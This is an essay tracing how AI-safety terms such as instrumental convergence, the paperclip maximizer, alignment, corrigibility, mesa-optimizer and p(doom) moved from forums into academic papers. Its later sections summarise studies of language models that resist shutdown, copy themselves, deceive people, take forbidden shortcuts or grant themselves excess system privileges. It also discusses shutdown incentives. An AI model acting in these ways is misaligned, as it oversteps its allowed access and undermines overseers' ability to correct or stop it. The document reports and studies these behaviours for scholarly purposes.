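Bostrom described more cases in which an agent would change its own goals. For example, if potential partners can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may benefit from coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake, because they will then trust it to honor a deal. He also gave survival less weight, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goal survives.

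He made a bolder claim about resources, with conditions. Expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks cheap technology or faces equally powerful rivals. But a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to send self-copying probes across the universe even if it cared only about its home planet, since it could use the extra matter for computers and defences.

Even a modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagined a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps checking its count. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 1 to the machine, that there is a 1 per cent chance it miscounted, and that each check cuts this chance to a tenth. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The machine always has a reason to check again if checking uses up nothing it values, but it stops after the first check if each one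 uses up something it values at 0.001. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on his condition that the machine has nothing better to do and can get more resources without giving up anything it cares about.

Bostrom's precise statement of his thesis also gave critics something definite to examine. Thorstad quotes it as a leading formulation and points out that it uses the word "implying" to join two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents are likely to pursue those means. He attacks the step from the first claim to the second with the example of a bank he would not rob.

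### Whom did Bostrom credit?

The 22 references in Bostrom's article include three works by Omohundro, two by Yudkowsky, and others by Shulman and Dewey. One reference is a 1997 piece from *Extropy Online*. Bostrom quotes a long passage from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter about pulp magazine covers that show alien monsters carrying off women, which assumes that a giant insect would find women attractive. He thanks three anonymous referees and nine people by name, including Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

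Bostrom mentions paperclips several times, again without giving a source. He also never uses "Friendly AI", the Institute's best-known term. It doesn't appear even in his reference to Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, because he lists that paper under the title of its longer version. A philosopher could learn a good deal of the Institute's thinking from this article without coming across the term.

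Bostrom (2014) took these ideas to a wider public in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press reissued in paperback two years later. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, the cover carries praise from Bill Gates, Elon Musk, the astronomer Martin Rees and Stuart Russell, and the acknowledgements thank Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind. The praise shows only that these people were willing to endorse the book, but few earlier works on the subject had reached such readers. Musk soon gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom.

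The group that coined the terms also came to rely on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and others called it the original book-length introduction to the basics of AI alignment theory in *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a short entry on the reference site Arbital. Arbital's *AI alignment* page jokingly described Bostrom as "secretly the inventor of Friendly AI".

### From Friendly AI to AI alignment

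By the end of 2014, both Russell and MIRI were using the language of alignment. That November, in an essay for an online discussion on Edge, Russell, co-author of the textbook that had cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, wrote that research on "value alignment" was "well worth pursuing".

Russell suggested a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person values from how they act. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee. The robot's goal should be to help people get what they value, not to get coffee for itself.

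The older arguments influenced the essay. Russell counted Omohundro's arguments among the more substantial ones, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a report by CSER, a Cambridge research centre he advised. He did not think anyone had proved that AI would end the world, but he thought a convincing argument that the possibility was more than tiny was enough.

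*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is very close to what Yudkowsky had meant by a Friendly AI. The introduction avoids the older term, although MIRI's stated purpose in 2000 had been to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the new agenda on 23 December. The surviving copy of the paper cites work from 2015, so somebody revised it after the announcement, and the definition may be slightly later than the title.

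Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into three parts: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. The third part had been a central aim of *Creating Friendly AI*. Separating the first part from the second was more useful, because it let researchers work on reliability without first deciding what is good.

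One of the agenda's examples is a system judged by how much diamond it leaves in the world. Its builders can define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but the system may represent the world in terms of quantum physics or something else that doesn't include atoms. The builders then need a way to identify diamond within that representation. This problem fits easily under "alignment", but "Friendly AI" would have been an odd name for it, because a diamond maximizer would be no friendlier than a paperclip maximizer.

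The agenda later reached the academic literature as a book chapter, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017). The title kept "aligning" but replaced "superintelligence" with the milder "machine intelligence".

### Why did the name change?

A forum discussion, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, includes the most detailed account of how the new name, "AI alignment", spread. The discussion traces it from Russell's essay to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, then to Yudkowsky in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. A newsletter and the Alignment Forum adopted it in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors followed in 2020.

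The beginning of this account is probably too simple, because MIRI used "Aligning" in the title of its agenda within weeks of Russell's essay, before Yudkowsky is supposed to have adopted the word. MIRI may have taken the word from the essay, heard it from Russell earlier, or chosen it independently.

The same account says that a 2002 AAAI paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter may have prompted Russell's wording, but marks this as a guess. Its claim that almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI is also a judgement that would be hard to test.

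GreaterWrong's *AI alignment*, a copy of another Arbital entry, gives reasons for preferring the new term, "alignment." It suggests pointing an AI in the right direction, as engineers point a rocket. "Control problem" sounds as if the rocket is already off course and someone has to wrestle with it. "AI safety" suggests an optional extra, although there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't collapse.

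These are reasons for rejecting "control problem" and "AI safety". The entry lists "Friendly AI" as another name for the field but does not explain why people stopped using it. A wiki note on the Alignment Forum dates the change to around 2015 but gives no reason either. The entry below the note suggests two possible reasons. It clarifies that a Friendly AI need not be friendly in the ordinary sense, and it says that readers often associate the term with Yudkowsky's own proposals. Both would be sensible reasons for a new name, but whether they caused the change is conjecture.

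The term "alignment" is also ambiguous. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, one commenter defines it as designing AI systems that produce the outcomes their creators want, and concedes that this clashes with Russell's use of "value alignment". Arbital's definition instead requires good outcomes in the real world. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator crush his opponents is aligned by the commenter's definition but not by Arbital's. It would not count as a Friendly AI either, because Yudkowsky's term required benefit to humanity. The newer term therefore makes it easier to overlook Hibbard's earlier question about who chooses an AI's values.

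### Friendly AI in 2024

The wiki note's further claim that current research no longer uses "friendly AI" is roughly true of the alignment community, but some other researchers still use the term. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed the subject in *Towards Friendly AI*, a preprint from Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich. They searched Google Scholar for the term and found no earlier comprehensive review.

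They credit Yudkowsky with proposing Friendly AI and describe several of his theories, including his 2001 design for an AI's goals. But they consider the existing definitions one-sided, because each covers only how people should treat AI or only how AI should keep people safe. Their definition adds "mutual respect, understanding, and trust" between humans and AI, and includes people's emotional needs.

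The technologies they review have little to do with the 2001 problem. Some explain a model's decisions, for instance by estimating how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. Others protect privacy by training on data that stays on people's own devices, or correct a model that treats one group worse than another. Still others recognise emotions from faces and voices, which the authors consider essential for interactions that feel empathetic or "friendly". Yudkowsky had capitalised "Friendly" to exclude this ordinary meaning.

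These aims are all worthwhile, but achieving them would not solve the problem the term was originally meant to address. The builders of a bank's lending program could make it explain every decision, protect customers' data and treat all groups equally, yet learn almost nothing about keeping a self-modifying superintelligence benevolent. Sun and colleagues present their technologies as groundwork for more advanced AI, not as a full solution, but they do not show how that groundwork would lead to one.

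MIRI replaced Friendly AI with alignment as its name for the whole problem, but the review by Sun and colleagues treats value alignment as one of several arguments in favour of Friendly AI, alongside altruism and Kant's ethics of duty. Its emphasis on mutual respect is closer to the view of Blake and colleagues, who in 2008 wanted people to treat machines as equals, than to the document Blake and colleagues were attacking.

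### Paperclips and convergence in 2026

The paperclip example has changed much less, though it is now credited to later works. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares the machine with King Midas, whose wish turned his loved ones to gold, and attributes the example to Bostrom's works of 2012 and 2014, omitting the 2003 conference paper and the Extropians list. In its version, programmers deliberately give the machine its paperclip goal, which is the reading Yudkowsky has tried to discourage by talking about "squiggles" instead.

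The paperclip maximizer has also become a label for experiments. Yufei He and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, although the paper was about whether language models would evade shutdown, copy themselves or deceive people. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios, and Alparslan and colleagues used it to track a model during training.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested six versions of the language model Qwen3 on the same scenarios, adding one of two short endings to each prompt. One ending encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, while the other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. In one of the larger versions, the share of answers showing such behaviour fell from 81.69 per cent with the first ending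 to 2.82 per cent with the second.

This shows how easily a user can steer the model, which was Hoscilowicz's main point. It is poor evidence for Bostrom's thesis, because a model that protects its ability to act when encouraged to may just be following instructions. The version of the same size that was not trained to follow instructions changed much less, from 60.00 to 25.35 per cent.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a better test of the thesis in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models ordinary computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the model can either ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each model did seven jobs under eight sets of conditions, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680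 runs.

Blocking the official route raised the rate at which models took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits Bostrom's reasoning, since the models took the shortcut more often when they needed it to finish the task. But two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so the results are weaker evidence that very different agents converge on the same behaviour.

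In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models manage a simulated Linux computer and looked for actions that gave a model more power than its task required. For example, a model asked to create an account that can only read files might also give itself full control of the machine. After correcting for the AI judge's errors, they estimated that the rate of such actions was between zero and about 5 per cent for each model. The judge caught every case when the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates were not just a result of it missing such behaviour.

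| Study | Models | Test | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoscilowicz | Six versions of Qwen3 | 76 written scenarios, with an encouraging or forbidding ending | 60.00–81.69% when encouraged, 2.82–25.35% when forbidden |
| Alparslan and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 stages of training | The same 76 scenarios | 11.8–46.1% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Ten models | 1,680 runs of computer jobs with a shortcut | 5.1% overall |
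| Azarm and colleagues | Seven models | 2,800 system administration tasks | 0 to about 5% per model |

The studies count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, models showed this behaviour much more often when writing about dramatic situations than when doing ordinary jobs, at least when no instruction forbade it.

The term also became looser in the experimental papers. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call all their shortcuts "IC behaviours" for brevity, while acknowledging that some may fall outside the thesis. Azarm and colleagues say the theory predicts that capable systems will seek power to accomplish "any goal", and cite Turner and colleagues for it instead of Bostrom. This omits Bostrom's qualification. He wrote of "almost any" final goal, and his formal statement covers only a wide range of final goals.

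Hoscilowicz treats "basic AI drives" and instrumental convergence as related but separate arguments. He cites Omohundro for the drives and three later papers, none by Bostrom, for instrumental convergence. He avoids the word "drives" when describing his own results because it implies a mental state that nobody has observed. Bostrom made nearly the same objection in 2012.

### What helps a term survive?

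The paperclip maximizer probably lasted partly because it is vivid. Readers can remember and retell the story without knowing any theory or who told it first. The AI box is just as easy to picture, but Yampolskiy still preferred "confinement" for his formal treatment. "Instrumental convergence" is not vivid, yet it is now a standard term. A memorable image seems to matter more for an example than for a technical term, which authors can define when they use it.

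A preference for neutral terms would explain both of the main replacements. This explanation also has the best direct evidence, because Bostrom said what he disliked about "drive" in the article that introduced his alternative. Arbital's objection that "control problem" sounds adversarial is similar. But "power-seeking" suggests human ambition even more strongly than "drive" does, and Thorstad used it in a title in 2026, as did Azarm and colleagues, so scholars evidently accept a loaded word when it describes what they want to study.

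Its close association with Yudkowsky may have hurt "Friendly AI", since using the term could seem to endorse his theory. "Alignment" was less tied to one author, as Russell and MIRI were both writing about it by the end of 2014. But "instrumental convergence" also began with one man, and researchers now use it without citing him. Sun and colleagues credited Yudkowsky with "Friendly AI" but redefined it for their own purposes.

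Fit with existing theory better explains which technical terms lasted. Philosophers already used "instrumental" for things valuable as means, and computer scientists had used "confinement" since 1973. "Friendly" had no connection to an established body of work. But the 2002 paper on "value alignment" had only 18 citations when the forum account appeared, despite a neutral name and an academic venue.

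There are too few terms to separate these explanations properly, and the 2002 paper suggests that none of the explanations is enough unless people need the word. By the time of the forum account, OpenAI had a team named "alignment" and DeepMind had published papers on the subject. A researcher who wanted to join the OpenAI team had a practical reason to use the word, whatever its merits.

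## Do later forum terms reach academic papers by the same route?

Bostrom first brought three of the early terms to academic readers in a 2003 conference paper, and in 2009 he did the same for another of Yudkowsky's coinages, "Pascal's mugging". In the post of that name, published on Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an enormous number of simulated people.

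The threat is almost certainly empty. But in some formal theories of reasoning, a hypothesis's probability depends on the length of the shortest computer program that can express it, and a short program can express a gigantic number. The five-character expression 3^^^3 stands for a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high, and the stranger's number is larger. An AI that multiplies probabilities by stakes could therefore let the threat outweigh everything else, however improbable it is.

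Yudkowsky had no solution to the problem he described in *Pascal's Mugging*. He writes there that he had discussed a variant in 2006 with Peter de Blanc and two others, and he offers the problem to "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias".

Two months later, de Blanc proved a related result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). His agent calculates the expected utility of an action by summing over every computable hypothesis about its environment. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. If the function is bounded, the sum converges. The preprint does not use the name "Pascal's mugging" or cite the post.

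The name reached academic literature in July 2009, when the philosophy journal *Analysis* published *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, the mathematician famous for arguing that belief in God is a good bet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one such day. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected net gain is therefore 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

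The first known academic use of the name came 21 months after Yudkowsky's post, with a footnote that credits him and gives the post's address. Bostrom had credited nobody for the paperclips in 2003, but a blog post with a title and a fixed address is much easier to credit than a half-remembered email. Bostrom's version of Yudkowsky's puzzle turns the threat into an offer. It also leaves out the AI, which probably helped the puzzle because philosophers could take it up without any interest in machines.

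### A word from Facebook

In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for a name for an idea MIRI had been discussing, and Robert Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning" ("corrigible" means capable of being corrected). The idea dates back to at least 2001, when the Institute gave the example of a car-painting AI that resists correction.

On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced "Corrigibility", which Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had written with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. A workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI's January 2015 conference accepted the paper. The people who had asked for the word took it to an academic meeting themselves, eight months after it appeared in a Facebook comment.

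Later papers credit the workshop paper. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) takes four requirements from it. An AI with a shutdown button should have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button, and no incentive to stop people from pressing it, to press it itself, or to build other agents that ignore it.

Carey and Everitt (2023) brought the subject into the refereed proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in AI with *Human Control*. They too trace the proposal to Soares and his co-authors, and they report that no algorithm had yet met all the original criteria, except in some toy problems. The first method proposed was to compensate the agent for being switched off. If Omohundro's chess robot expects 1,000 more wins, its builders credit it with 1,000 wins at shutdown, so it scores the same whether or not it is switched off. However, this also leaves it with no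 reason to keep the off switch working.

None of this shows a reader that Miles coined the term. Even Yudkowsky said on the Alignment Forum that he remembered coining it. After another member found the Facebook thread, he agreed that Miles had invented it. Nobody has settled the origin of the paperclip example with similar evidence.

The meaning has also loosened. In 2017 Paul Christiano wrote that he was using the word "in the broadest possible sense", which included actively helping people stay in control. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies the word to goals instead of agents and calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes "requested through designated channels". The word had reached one of the field's leading conferences 12 years after the Facebook comment, but readers there could not assume it had its 2015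 definition.

### A forum post and a preprint in the same week

The Alignment Forum's copy of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduces "mesa-optimization" as a new word. Evan Hubinger posted it under the username evhub, as a series dated 31 May. MIRI announced the same work as a preprint in *New paper* (2019), dated 7 June, and noted that the forum version had come out that week.

During training, a learning algorithm searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself work by searching through possible plans for those that score well by some standard of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a program a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

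The two standards may differ, and Yudkowsky says he had this inner alignment failure in mind with the paperclips. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that has learned to seek red things will score as well as one that seeks doors, until the builders paint the doors blue and add other red objects. The paper also defines the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment".

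Hubinger and colleagues wanted their term to replace Yudkowsky's "optimization daemons", which they thought misleading, partly because it made programs sound like people. Bostrom had objected to "drive" for much the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues still cite Yudkowsky's page on daemons, and eight of their 35 references are to blog posts, forum posts or wiki pages, listed alongside journal articles. They also thank Carl Shulman, as Omohundro and Chalmers had.

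The definition of academic literature used for the early terms excludes preprints, so the first academic use of "mesa-optimizer" came after the preprint, at an uncertain date. But researchers could read and cite the preprint immediately, so the distinction mattered much less in 2019 than in 2003.

### A joke becomes a statistic

"P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and became prominent much later.

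By 2025, p(doom) was in the titles of preprints. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), examines why Yampolskiy puts the figure at 99 per cent while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero. A month later, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) split the figure into four probabilities to build scenarios for economic growth. It takes experts' estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group.

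*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls p(doom) "a serious metric" and cites Field to explain what "doom" covers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) refers readers to Wikipedia. The term thus reached scholars after it was already famous, and they credit whichever public source was most convenient.

Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with a calculation by John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

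The number is often ambiguous as well. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence this century, and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Her p(doom) is 40 per cent if she assumes that superintelligence arrives and 20 per cent if she doesn't, and a list of experts' figures may not show which she meant. Some forum members want to drop the expression, and one post is titled *Stop talking about p(doom)*, but it spread to academic papers.

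| Term | Coinage | First known paper | Gap | Who carried it | Credit for the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mugging | October 2007, blog post | July 2009, journal article | 21 months | Bostrom | Footnote with the post's address |
| Corrigibility | May 2014, Facebook comment | January 2015, workshop paper | 8 months | MIRI, with Armstrong | Later papers cite the workshop paper |
| Mesa-optimizer | May–June 2019, forum and preprint | June 2019, preprint | About a week | Its inventors | The paper is its own source |
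| P(doom) | Late 2000s, by one account | February 2025 or earlier, preprint | Up to about 15 years | No one person known | Wikipedia and later works |

Only "Pascal's mugging" clearly repeats the early pattern, in which an established scholar picked up a term from the online circle and used it in print. The short gaps between coinage and publication show how quickly inventors could publish their own terms, so they aren't evidence that other people adopted those terms any faster.

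### Should forum posts be on arXiv?

In 2003, an author needed a conference or journal to produce something citable. By 2019, authors usually used arXiv, a free preprint server that many machine learning researchers read daily. More authors also worked for organizations well known to academics. According to a 2026 count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

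In August 2022, forum members still disagreed about whether putting many more of their posts on arXiv was worth the effort. Supporters pointed out that Google Scholar indexes arXiv, so a paper there can collect citations, and other researchers can see who had an idea first. A consultant who used to summarize evidence for governments and companies gave a strong argument for anyone who wants to influence policy, reporting that they had almost always excluded anything that such databases did not index.

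One sceptic replied that people searching for a topic in AI safety would find the forums first, so a copy on arXiv added little except status. Others mentioned reports that their authors had deliberately kept quiet for fear of speeding up AI development.

The work involved was a better objection to turning posts into papers. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and a co-author spent at least 20 more. The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested that anything that took less than 300 hours probably should not go on arXiv.

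ArXiv rejected a well-regarded post that Neel Nanda submitted on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after it has memorised its training examples. It turned down both a crude printout of the web page and a properly typeset version, and gave no reason for rejecting the second.

Muehlhauser weighed the same pros and cons in 2011, when the alternative was a journal that might take two years. A preprint is much easier to publish, but writing one still changes the language. One participant in the 2022 debate asked for an editable file instead of a finished PDF, because an academic paper would probably be worded differently from a LessWrong post. Some forum terms presumably disappear at this stage, so a search of published papers would miss them.

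### What the counts measure

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 arXiv papers. They used a language model to place texts with similar titles and abstracts close together, then sorted the texts into five groups. Most of the theoretical work, including research on the foundations of alignment and on human values, was on the forum, while most of the applied work, such as training agents or making language models safer, was on arXiv.

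Their arXiv collection built on a list from 2020, so it missed many later papers and at first seemed to show publication collapsing after 2019. When they trained a program to find the missing papers, they found that publication on arXiv was growing about as fast as the forum. The division between theory and application is more believable, because the conference figures look similar four years later.

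Those figures cover every paper accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026, except those at NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to be counted. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Of the safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 27 are on agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to MIRI's old agenda.

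Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors with the same label, significantly more than expected by chance. Five per cent of papers supplied over 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of same-label collaborations rose to 90.7 per cent. Contact between the two communities therefore depends on a few people, much as the early terms depended on Bostrom and a handful of others to reach academic papers.

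The division is less complete than it looks from the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller labelled 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, meaning their work matched keywords from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints, where much of the forum's work goes.

None of these projects traced individual terms. Kirchner and colleagues measured the similarity of whole texts, and two papers can be similar without sharing any forum terms. The conference count classified papers by subject, so a paper about machines that resist shutdown would qualify whether or not it used the word "corrigible". Roytburg and Miller did use vocabulary, but only to sort the papers, with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They found that people who use one set of words seldom write papers with people who use the other. This cannot show that differences in vocabulary cause the separation,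 because the groups were defined by their vocabulary.

One could test this directly by searching the full text of the conference papers for terms such as "mesa-optimizer" and then checking the authors' ties to the forums. The 2026 project has already collected much of the information on those ties.

### Fast exchange or a closed circle?

The main argument for the forums is speed. Hubinger and colleagues could publish a new vocabulary, hear objections and have a citable preprint within days. Yudkowsky found a name for a problem by asking his readers. Kirchner and colleagues say researchers communicate this way because it is fast, but add that the practice makes the field opaque and hard for newcomers to enter. Muehlhauser's complaint about the dozens of interdependent posts still applied a decade later.

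Some insiders worry about how this looks to outsiders. In the arXiv debate, one called the safety literature needlessly disconnected from the rest of machine learning. Another wanted a way to share work without seeming to belong to "a somewhat weird group". Jargon probably adds to that impression, since a reader who sees "mesa-optimizer" in an abstract has to learn a new word and can guess where it came from.

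But Roytburg and Miller trace the split between safety and ethics to disagreements about priorities and methods, which a common vocabulary would not remove. Many ethics researchers think that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers with an engineering background complain that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system.

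Shared funding could also keep a community closed, because researchers have reason to use the language of whoever pays them. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, is by far the biggest philanthropic supporter in the conference data. Authors thank it in 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the next funder, but that is only about 5 per cent of the papers whose text the project could retrieve. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list, compared with 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026.

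These figures are minimums, because the search covered a chosen list of organisations and could miss a credit in an appendix. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from people outside the old network, which is evidence against the idea that the network's money controls the field. It is less clear that the network's vocabulary has reached these people. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 286 of the papers, and a researcher can do it well without knowing the term "mesa-optimizer".
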